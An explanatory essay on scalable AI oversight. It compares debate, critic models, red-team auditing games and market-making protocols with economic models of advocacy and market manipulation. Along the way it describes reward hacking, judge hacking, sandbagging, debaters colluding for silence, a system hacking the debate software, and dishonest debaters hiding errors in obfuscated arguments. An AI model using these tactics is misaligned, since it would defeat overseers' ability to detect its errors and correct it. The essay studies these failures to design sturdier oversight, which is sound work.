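# When adversarial checks can replace explicit safeguards in AI oversight

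## What an adversarial check is and what it needs in order to work

AI oversight means judging what an AI system produces and correcting the system when it goes wrong. Much of it happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the rating. Both methods need a rater who can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as the models improve. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to reward the right behaviour when the supervisor cannot fully check it.

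Even experienced reviewers miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed code in which other contractors had planted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but language models still caught substantially more of the bugs. Training makes such lapses worse, because if raters reliably overlook some kind of error, the model learns that making it earns reward. This is reward hacking, which means earning more reward while doing the intended task no better, or worse. In judge hacking, a system wins by exploiting the systematic errors of the judge, the person or weaker model whose verdict decides the outcome.

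An adversarial check is an oversight arrangement that rewards one party for exposing another's errors. The hope is that a supervisor who could never have found a flaw will recognise it once it is pointed out. An explicit safeguard is a rule, limit, audit or penalty aimed directly at gaming, and it works whether or not any opponent has a reason to help. However, somebody has to think of a trick before writing a rule against it, and a motivated opponent might find tricks that nobody thought of. Whether this is enough for adversarial checks to replace safeguards depends on how each party is rewarded.

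### Debate, critics and red teams

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them argue against each other before a human judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. Each system answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, not survey every destination. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Formal results support the claim, but Irving and colleagues treat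 whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

Later versions reward the debaters in different ways. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes debates in which the judge's confidence sets the reward. If the judge ends up 75% sure of answer A, debater A gets a small gain and debater B a small loss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solves a maths problem and the other argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model then votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and its opponent's is 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two vote for the solver gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

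Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew about. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a consultant changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. An opponent therefore seems to help, at least when the judges are human.

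A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output. McAleese and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained theirs on code with planted bugs. The critic wrote several critiques of each program, and contractors who knew the bug's location rated them. A reward model learned to predict those ratings, and the critic was trained to get high predicted ratings. This critic gains by pleasing a well-informed rater, and the model that wrote the code loses nothing when the critic succeeds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also made the two sides less opposed, since their critic may agree with the solution and both sides can win. The critic of Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, gains only what the solver loses.

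In computer security, the US standards agency NIST defines a red team as people authorised to imitate an attacker and a blue team as those who defend the organisation's systems (*Red Team Blue Team Approach*). Another NIST glossary entry, *White Team*, describes the neutral group that enforces the rules and scores both sides, which is roughly the judge's job. In AI work, the red team may hide a flaw for the blue team to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, some of which concealed what they could do on tests ("sandbagging"), and beat the blue team that tried to identify them. To win outright, the blue team had to put at least 90% confidence on every sandbagger and no more than 50% on any innocent model, so it could not win by accusing them all. It also had to support each accusation with evidence the referee could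 understand.

### Explicit safeguards

Kenton and colleagues capped the critic's text at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and subtracted reward in proportion to the excess. This is an explicit safeguard against the known trick of winning by length. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends another safeguard for judges that score an answer without a reference solution. The judge must commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's, which doesn't require an opponent to do anything.

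Adversarial checks and explicit safeguards can be combined, as they were in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which used debate with word limits. In preliminary runs without the limits, the critic's output grew longer and it won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured long critiques. Debate reduced reward hacking only with this safeguard in place. An adversarial check may therefore make some safeguards unnecessary while still depending on others to work.

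### What an objection has to pay

A small formula shows where the trouble comes from. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has measured these quantities for a real system in this form. A challenger pays a cost *c* to raise an objection and earns *R* if the judge upholds it. The judge upholds sound objections with probability *p* and unsound ones with probability *q*. A challenger who cares only about reward will make sound objections when

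*pR* > *c*

and will refrain from unsound ones only when

*qR* < *c*.

If *R* = 10, *c* = 2, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, a sound objection brings the challenger 6 on average and an unsound one brings 3. Both are more than *c*, so the challenger has a reason to object to everything, even though the judge is twice as likely to uphold a sound objection as an unsound one.

Any of three changes would make unsound objections unprofitable while keeping sound ones profitable. Raising the cost to 4 gives a sound objection a net gain of 2 and an unsound one a net loss of 1. Cutting the prize to 5 means sound objections bring in 3 and unsound ones 1.5, against a cost of 2, so a smaller reward for catching errors can, counterintuitively, make a check more honest. The judge can also improve until *q* falls below 0.2. Each change puts the ratio *c*/*R* between *q* and *p*. If the judge upholds sound and unsound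 objections equally often, no such ratio exists and adjusting the prize will not help.

The formula is generous in using the same *c* for both kinds of objection, since inventing a flaw may well take less effort than finding one. In many AI set-ups, the critic also loses almost nothing by objecting. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the critic comments on every solution and receives whatever votes the solver fails to get. One of their prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but a critic that does so can expect almost no votes, while a spurious complaint might win one or two. With *c* near zero, any *q* above zero gives the critic a reason to make spurious objections. A penalty for failed objections would give the critic something to lose, but that penalty is itself an explicit safeguard.

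In practice, *q* varies. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics sometimes reported nonexistent bugs, and that longer critiques were more likely to include them. Elasky and colleagues got better results in three of their five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In those three, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and judges did not reject many more correct ones. But the researchers did not train the critic to win, so the temptation in the formula was mostly absent.

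### Five conditions

The inequalities, and the things they take for granted, give five conditions for an adversarial check to work.

1. Someone gains by exposing the error. This is *pR* > *c*. If the search is long or expensive enough, *c* passes *pR* and the flaw survives even though somebody could have found it.

2. Someone is able to find the error. The formula starts from a challenger who already has a sound objection in hand, and no prize will produce one that the challenger cannot see. Irving and colleagues accordingly want debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate brought no benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at it.

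3. The judge recognises a sound objection, so that *p* is well above *q*. Having a good critic is not sufficient for this. In those same two pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony. Bowman worried about human judges too, who may have blind spots that no amount of practice removes. Judge hacking is an attack on this condition: it leaves the rules of the contest alone and works on the judge's habits.

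4. Nobody can move the measure that settles the contest. The probabilities *p* and *q* mean something only while the evidence and the scoring stay out of the parties' reach. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin. When debaters reveal part of a document or an image, the revealed part has to be genuine. They also raise a more drastic possibility, that a capable system hacks the debate software from inside so that both sides win forever.

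5. The parties stay opposed. Suppose, with the original numbers, that whatever the challenger wins comes out of the other side's pocket. A sound objection is worth 4 to the challenger after costs, and it costs the other side 6 on average. Any private payment between 4 and 6 in return for silence leaves both of them better off. A contest that looks strictly opposed can thus leave room for a deal, because objecting costs something and silence is free. Whether two AI systems could strike and keep such a deal is a separate question. Irving and colleagues saw a related danger in paying both debaters when both seem honest, since the two could then coordinate on lies that fit together.

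A check can meet four of these requirements and still fail. Even with a sharp critic, it fails if the judge believes whatever it hears last. It also fails if the critic has been induced to stay silent, because even a perfect judge then has no objections to consider.

### Markets as a comparison

Financial and prediction markets have relied on something like an adversarial check for much longer than AI has. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens and trades at 40 cents, and a trader has good reason to think the chance is 70%. Each contract the trader buys has an expected profit of 30 cents, and the buying pushes the price up towards 70 cents. The trader therefore has a reason to correct the error without being appointed to do so. If somebody else had pushed the price down on purpose, the trader's profit would come from that person's losses. Markets also keep records of prices and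 trades, so economists can study what happened after attempts at manipulation, even in markets with very few traders, but AI oversight has nothing comparable yet.

Some researchers have tried to build a market into the oversight process. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training one model to predict what a person will believe about a question at the end of a discussion, and a second model to produce arguments that move the person away from that prediction. The first model acts as the market maker, with its prediction as the price, and the second acts as the trader. In theory, when the prediction stops moving, no remaining argument would change the person's mind. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies this approach with language models as the traders, instead of having a judge decide.

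Hubinger's version also shows a limit of the market analogy. A prediction market normally pays out on an event, but Hubinger's is settled by the person's final belief. A prediction can therefore be stable and profitable but wrong, and Hubinger concedes that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. Ordinary debate has the same problem, because the judge's verdict ends the contest and often no later outcome reveals a mistake. Kenton and colleagues chose maths problems because the answers are known, but they used those answers only to measure the effect of debate training. The training itself used the judge's votes, as it would have to when nobody knows the answer.

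Debate also differs from an open market in who can take part. Anyone with money and better information can join a market, so an error has to get past many people with different knowledge. A debater faces one opponent, which is frequently the same model. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both roles. Irving and colleagues make a decent argument for this, which is that identical debaters are evenly matched. But if one copy fails to notice something, the other will probably miss it too.

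Losing also has different consequences in markets and in AI debate. A trader who bets against a price that was right loses money and has less to trade with next time, which gradually removes bad judgement from the market. In self-play training, losing a debate does change the model, but the same model plays both the losing critic and the winning solver, and it starts the next round with no fewer resources. In experiments without training, like those of Carro and colleagues, losing has no effect on the debater.

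Oversight also has some advantages over a market. An oversight designer can require a critic to examine every answer, choose the reward and set how much the critic loses by objecting, while a market may have no trader who cares that a price is wrong. Bowman's own comparison was with a criminal trial, where the court hears both sides because everyone's motives are suspect. That comparison is probably closer, because a trial has two sides and a fallible judge, and often nothing happens afterwards to show who was right. But a trial also relies on rules of evidence and penalties for perjury, not just on the rivalry between lawyers.

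## Why opposing interests should bring errors to light

The usual defence of the adversarial trial is that each side will tell the court what the other would rather leave out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) worked out when competition between interested parties brings all the relevant information to a less informed decision-maker. They found that competition was unnecessary in some cases and not enough in others.

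### What rivals disclose

In this kind of model, the parties can stay silent but cannot forge evidence. Suppose a car dealer holds an inspection report that grades a used car from 1 to 5. A shrewd buyer who knows that the report exists and that the dealer wants a high price will assume the worst if the dealer withholds it. A dealer with a 5 will therefore show it. So will a dealer with a 4, because the buyer would take silence to mean a lower grade, and the same reasoning applies down the scale. The buyer learns the grade from one self-interested source, and a competitor would add no information.

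A more trusting buyer takes silence to mean an average car, so dealers with a car graded 1 or 2 hide the report and overcharge. If a rival dealer with a different car to sell also has a copy of the report, the rival publishes every low grade and the first dealer publishes every high one, so the buyer doesn't have to be shrewd. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition like this can make up for a decision-maker's ignorance and naivety if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

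But suppose both cars are diesels, and both dealers know that the city is about to ban diesels. Each dealer wants to make the sale, but both want the buyer to choose one of the two cars, so neither mentions the ban. The same thing could happen in a debate about holidays. Once Alice has committed to Alaska and Bob to Bali, neither gains by pointing out that the traveller can't afford either trip. Competition therefore brings out the facts that matter only if, for each one, some party knows it, can prove it and does better by revealing it.

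### Why hire two partisans

Someone usually has to look for the evidence, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may look harder than one neutral investigator. The argument assumes that the decision-maker cannot observe how hard anyone searches, and that pay depends on the decision rather than on the evidence itself.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, an official can approve project A, approve project B or do nothing. For each project, searching for supporting evidence costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. If evidence turns up for only one project, the official approves that project. If it turns up for both or neither, the official does nothing.

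A neutral investigator who earns *w* whenever the official approves something gets 0.3*w* − 1 on average from searching one side. Searching both sides leads to an approval with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it brings 0.42*w* − 2 on average. The second search adds little because a second find cancels the first. *w* must reach 8.33 before searching both sides pays as well as searching one, and the official then spends 3.5 on average for work that costs 2.

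Two advocates, each paid only if their own project wins, do the same work for less. Each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a prize of 4.76 covers the cost of searching, and the official pays 2 on average. The difference grows as searches succeed more often. With a success rate of 0.6, no prize will persuade the neutral investigator to search both sides, because searching one side leads to an approval 60% of the time and searching both only 48%. A neutral investigator who did find evidence for both projects would also be tempted to hide one side's.

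AI debate has the same incentive structure, because the judge's verdict determines the reward. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, also allows pay to depend on the information provided, and still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

But partisans also conceal information. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied a single adviser whose opinion differs from the decision-maker's. As the difference widens, the adviser has a stronger incentive to gather information but passes on less of it. A second partisan can reveal what the first withholds only by finding the same evidence independently.

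### Debate as a game

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, by contrast, the debaters don't need to collect evidence, because they can already reason better than the judge. The difficulty is getting a weak judge to benefit from that reasoning. Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

A debater who changes argument halfway loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Lines of argument the debate never explores still count, since either debater would have taken one if it had been better. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can tell which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play and counting the score.

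They used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they need, to measure how much this adds to a judge's powers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The judge here is a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, that answers yes or no.

- Alone, the judge computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q*. This covers the class P, the problems that are easy to solve.
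- With one adviser who supplies a solution *x*, the judge only has to check it. The answer is yes if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) say yes. This is NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check.
- With an opponent, the answer is yes if Alice has some *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) says yes for every reply *y* that Bob could make.
- With polynomially many alternating moves, debate reaches PSPACE.

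PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The proof is short because complexity theorists had already shown that any PSPACE problem can be written in the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...". Alice makes the "there is" moves and Bob makes the "for every" moves. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes; otherwise, Bob does.

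Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. The judge asks for the count in each half, and Alice says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. These add up to 26, so at least one count must be wrong, and Bob points to the second, which should be 10. Alice splits that half into 6 and 5, Bob points to the 5, and so on. After about seven splits Alice is defending something like "99 is prime", which the judge can refute by dividing by 3. For numbers up to a trillion this takes about 40 splits, and the judge still only adds pairs of numbers and checks whether one number is prime at the end.

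However, Bob has to know which half is wrong at every split. He can do this in the PSPACE theorem because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if not. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, so this is another case where the parties can withhold evidence but not forge it.

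Even strong debaters can run out of time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of a question whose answer is yes only if *K* facts all hold. In the worst case, the debate needs *K* rounds. In other debates, the outcome stays open until the last move, and a dishonest debater can stall until the judge gives up and goes with a first impression.

### How much the judge has to read

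A debate that works in theory could still take up too much of a person's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore counted the bits that the judge must read from the question and the transcript. In their main technique, cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one faulty step. The judge reads the location Bob gives, then Alice's result for that step and its two inputs.

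If the computation has *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading some constant multiple of log *n* bits are those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE that allows some fixed help for each question length.

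They conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 reads, however hard the problem. That is a little optimistic, because the theorem allows a constant multiple. If checking the debate itself takes a trillion steps, their formula gives 43. That is still few, but each read is part of an exact logical check, and most real disagreements don't reduce to one. The transcript may also be enormous, and the debaters are again assumed to have unlimited computing power. The paper lists as an open problem whether the saving survives without that assumption.

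### A market in arguments

*AI safety via market making* replaces the second debater with a predictor, a model that estimates how a person will end up answering a question. Suppose the predictor first gives a 40% chance that the person will answer yes. The other model, the trader, then produces an argument that moves the person to 70%. The trader's reward and the predictor's loss both grow with the size of the gap, which here is 30 points. The two models repeat this until the predictor's estimate stops changing, and the designers then keep the predictor and discard the trader.

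A single trader thus fills both advocates' roles, since it can profit from a misleading argument in one step and from refuting it in the next. Hubinger expects this to expose the person to every potentially convincing argument, whereas a debate brings out only the best case for each of two positions.

The trader must also be myopic, meaning it cares only about its reward for the current step. A trader that planned ahead could release information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. To prevent long-term scheming, *From Competition to Coordination* likewise relies on agents that have no access to past information.

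A commenter on Hubinger's proposal argued that market making is much weaker than debate, closer to NP than to PSPACE. Suppose the task is to add up a list of *N* numbers, and each argument may combine only two. Market making would need a transcript about as long as the list, while debate would need one proportional to log *N*, because the debaters can keep narrowing their dispute to one half of the list. Hubinger replied that a person who can ask the predictor for the sum of each half gets the same shortcut. This works only if the predictor already gets the halves right, an ability that training would have to build up from short lists.

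### Obfuscated arguments

All of this theory assumes that an honest debater can find the lie. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. The dishonest debaters soon found ways around the original rules. They dodged questions, used ambiguous words and decided later what they had meant, or kept returning the debate to the same point.

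Rivalry alone had not stopped the tricks, so the researchers added a rule against each one as an explicit safeguard. Debaters had to state their claims and objections explicitly. An AI debater's opponent could pin down an ambiguous statement by questioning a copy of the debater saved earlier, which did not know where the debate had gone since. In the human debates, a teammate stood in for the copy. Debaters lost a few points when they chose where the debate went next, which stopped the looping.

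One trick survived, in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with a very large number that everyone knows is composite but nobody can factor.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob knows that it isn't, because of a quick test: raise 2 to the power 8,050 and divide by 8,051. A prime would leave a remainder of 1, and this leaves 2,274. The test proves that 8,051 has a divisor but gives no hint of what the divisor is. Alice now makes four claims:

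1. No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,051.
2. No number from 24 to 45 divides it.
3. No number from 46 to 67 divides it.
4. No number from 68 to 89 divides it.

If all four claims were true, 8,051 would be prime, since any composite number of that size has a divisor below 90. The first three are true, but the last is false because 8,051 = 83 × 97. If Bob has only his test to go on, he must guess which claim to attack, then guess again when Alice splits that claim up. His chance of ending on 83 is 1 in 88. On the other 87 paths, the judge does one division, finds that Alice was right about that number, and awards her the debate.

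With a number this small, Bob could try all 88 divisors. No known method is fast enough for a number with hundreds of digits, although the quick test still works. Alice doesn't know where her error is either, so inspecting her reasoning would not reveal it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because an honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is harder than testing. More worrying is their general recipe, in which the dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then assumes it and builds on it. They also show with formal logic that a false claim can always be split in this way. Two rounds of splitting produce four statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. With more rounds, the dishonest debater can make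 the chance of finding the false statement as small as they want.

An honest argument can look the same to the judge. It may also be long, with many steps that all have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can say there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments in which less than half of each tree already had around 30 claims. The sharpest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which is hard for anyone.

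The evidence for the problem consists of worked examples, with no measured success rate. Barnes said in the discussion that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the team could construct such arguments for all the physics questions it had been studying.

The adversarial check fails here because Bob cannot find the error, even though he has every reason to expose it and the judge would recognise it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the problems that debate can solve shrink from PSPACE to a class called MA. These are roughly the problems with a written proof that a fast checker with access to random numbers can verify, so the debaters might as well write out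 the whole proof.

### Writing everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras more or less accept that conclusion in doubly-efficient debate, which they introduced in 2023. Alice has to write out her full argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob checks the steps and points to a wrong one, and the judge looks only at that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discusses how doubly-efficient debate relates to the obfuscation problem.

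For 8,051, Alice would write out all 88 divisions. Bob would repeat them and find that 83 divides 8,051 evenly, using about as much computation as Alice did. This method guarantees that an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win, and the judge may need to make only one judgment. Obfuscation fails because every step is written out and easy to check.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that it requires long written arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Under the doubly-efficient rules, the AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary debate, it would defend only the line that the reviewer attacked. Some sound arguments are too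 long to write out in full, so this protocol cannot be used for them.

### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, still zooms in, but Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats until a human judges the last one. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size, and Bob loses the same number.

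Bob can now defend himself against the claim about 8,051 by reporting his uncertainty honestly. He says that exactly one of the 88 possible divisors divides 8,051, and that each has a 1 in 88 chance. If Alice picks a number and says that Bob is too doubtful about it, she is right 87 times in 88 and gains 1/88 each time, but loses 87/88 in the remaining case. Her average gain is zero, and she could do better only by knowing where her own error was. Alice also gets an opening reward for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the whole claim, but Bob puts the chance that 8,051 is prime at zero.

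The paper proves two things about this game:

- An honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims, and whose argument is stable, gets at least a certain positive reward on average, whatever Bob does. The stakes rise with each round, so she can recover what a lying Bob took from her earlier.
- For any strategy of a dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average reward close to what her rate of correct answers deserves. This is true even if her argument is unstable.

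An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being flipped from its true value, the conclusion flips with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose a conclusion holds if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. For the list of 88 divisors, *ρ* is 88, because a single error overturns the conclusion.

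This also makes things harder for honest debaters. The number 8,053 is prime, and an honest Alice could try to prove it with the same kind of list. Bob could give the same estimates as before, and she would gain only 1/88 by correcting one of them. The protocol cannot distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one, so it rejects the argument, and she has to find a more robust one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable demand where fuzzy human judgments are involved, and it is a cautious one. But the debate will not establish a true claim that has only delicate proofs.

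The other assumptions are also demanding. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 4,096 with four subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the computation is "comparable" only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The guarantee against lying holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's.

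The paper shows that Alice answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly if neither player could gain more than *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) by playing differently, where *d* is the depth of the debate. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and *ε* = 1%, each player must come within 0.00004 of their best possible score, in a game whose last round alone is worth up to 1. Researchers have since tried training models on this game, but no training method guarantees that precision.

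An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Sampling instead of searching

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors, and if it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, until a person judges the last one.

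Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. He sets the weights so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is *ρ*, which Li and colleagues show is the same quantity used to define stability. Complexity theorists call it fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she lied about must have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

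Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, when in fact fewer than half do. Then at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of those by checking a single paper at random. If she said that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single bad paper would overturn the result, but Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore don't let her rely on such a narrow majority.

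Over *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, and about 300 independent runs raise it to 99%. Checking every final claim would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million. Honesty is now the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each individual question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

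Bob needs to understand the structure of the argument and follow the sampling rule, but he no longer has to know where the lie is, or even whether there is one. This makes him close to a random auditor. The ban on sensitive arguments is itself an explicit safeguard. The strongest guarantee against obfuscation therefore comes from a protocol that relies on explicit safeguards and requires little ingenuity from the opponent.

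*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, so they assume that the person who settles the last subclaim is infallible. The paper's own model has a single AI system and no opponent, but it allows the person to make mistakes. Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If a person carries out 95% of checks correctly and one failure means rejection, a true claim survives ten checks only about 60% of the time.

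By the same arithmetic, if the judge is wrong about 1% of final claims, an honest Alice would win all 300 sampling runs only about 5% of the time. The rules could allow a few losses, but an honest Alice would lose 1% of runs and a dishonest one might lose as few as 2.5%, so telling them apart would take many more runs. This also assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, and more runs won't help if the judge is consistently wrong about some kind of claim.

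## How traders undo a manipulated price

The theory of debate relies on strong assumptions about the players, and the experiments testing it are still small. Markets provide more evidence because people have often tried to distort prices.

Suppose a candidate's supporter buys election contracts until the price rises from 40 to 60 cents, although nothing about the race has changed. This is manipulation, which means trading to move a price rather than to act on information. Anyone who thinks the new price is too high can profit by selling.

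However, the sellers have to believe that the supporter has no private information. A buyer who had seen a damaging story about the rival candidate would push the price up in the same way, and selling to that buyer would lose money.

### Trading with someone who may know more

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a market in which nobody can tell these buyers apart. The simplest version has one round of trading and three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what an asset will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and sets the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

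Two numbers describe the market. The standard deviation of the asset's value, σᵥ, measures how much there is to know. The standard deviation of the noise traders' combined order, σᵤ, measures how much random trading there is. A large total could mean good news or just a lot of random buying, so the market maker moves the price only part of the way. Each extra unit ordered raises it by

λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ).

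This price impact is small when there is a lot of noise, because an order then reveals little about the asset. The informed trader also holds back, since each extra unit bought makes all the others dearer. The best possible order earns the informed trader, on average,

σᵥσᵤ / 2.

If σᵥ = 10 and σᵤ = 100, each unit traded moves the price by 0.05. When the asset is worth 10 more than people expected, the informed trader buys 100 units, which pushes the price up by 5 and leaves a profit of 5 per unit, or 500 in all. That is also the average profit over all the values the asset might have. On average, the noise traders lose 500 and the market maker breaks even.

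Now add a manipulator who wants to move the price in a direction that nobody else knows. The manipulator's orders are more noise to the other traders. If these orders have a standard deviation of 75 and are independent of everything else, the total noise is √(100² + 75²) = 125. The price impact falls to 0.04, so the informed trader can buy a quarter more for the same effect on the price, and the expected profit rises to 625. The manipulator loses 225 of this and the noise traders lose the other 400, which is less than they lost before.

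The manipulator doesn't make the price more accurate, though. In this version of the model, trading halves the variance in people's uncertainty about the asset's value, however much noise there is, so the typical error falls from 10 to about 7.1 with or without the manipulator. (With continuous trading, the price reflects all the private information by the end.) Kyle notes that even this neutral result depends on an informed trader who doesn't mind risk.

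Accuracy improves only if the larger profit attracts another informed trader. Suppose anyone can pay 250 to learn the asset's value. Without the manipulator, one informed trader would make 500 before paying for the information, but two would compete and make only about 236 each, so the second stays out. The manipulator's losses raise the profit for two traders to about 295 each, which covers the second trader's research, so both pay. A third trader would reduce the profit to 180 each, and so stays out. Competition between the two informed traders puts more of what they know into the price, and its typical error falls to about 5.8.

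### How a manipulator could improve a price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, built this idea into a version of Kyle's model. Their manipulator has a target price, unknown to the other traders, and minds more the further the actual price is from it. Hanson and Oprea found that the average target doesn't affect prices, and that more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

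The example illustrates the first result. If everyone expects the manipulator to buy 60 units, the market maker subtracts 60 from the total before setting the price. Only the unexpected part of the order affects the price, and that part is noise. The second result, about research, is possible but not guaranteed. The 2004 working paper had a bolder title, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*.

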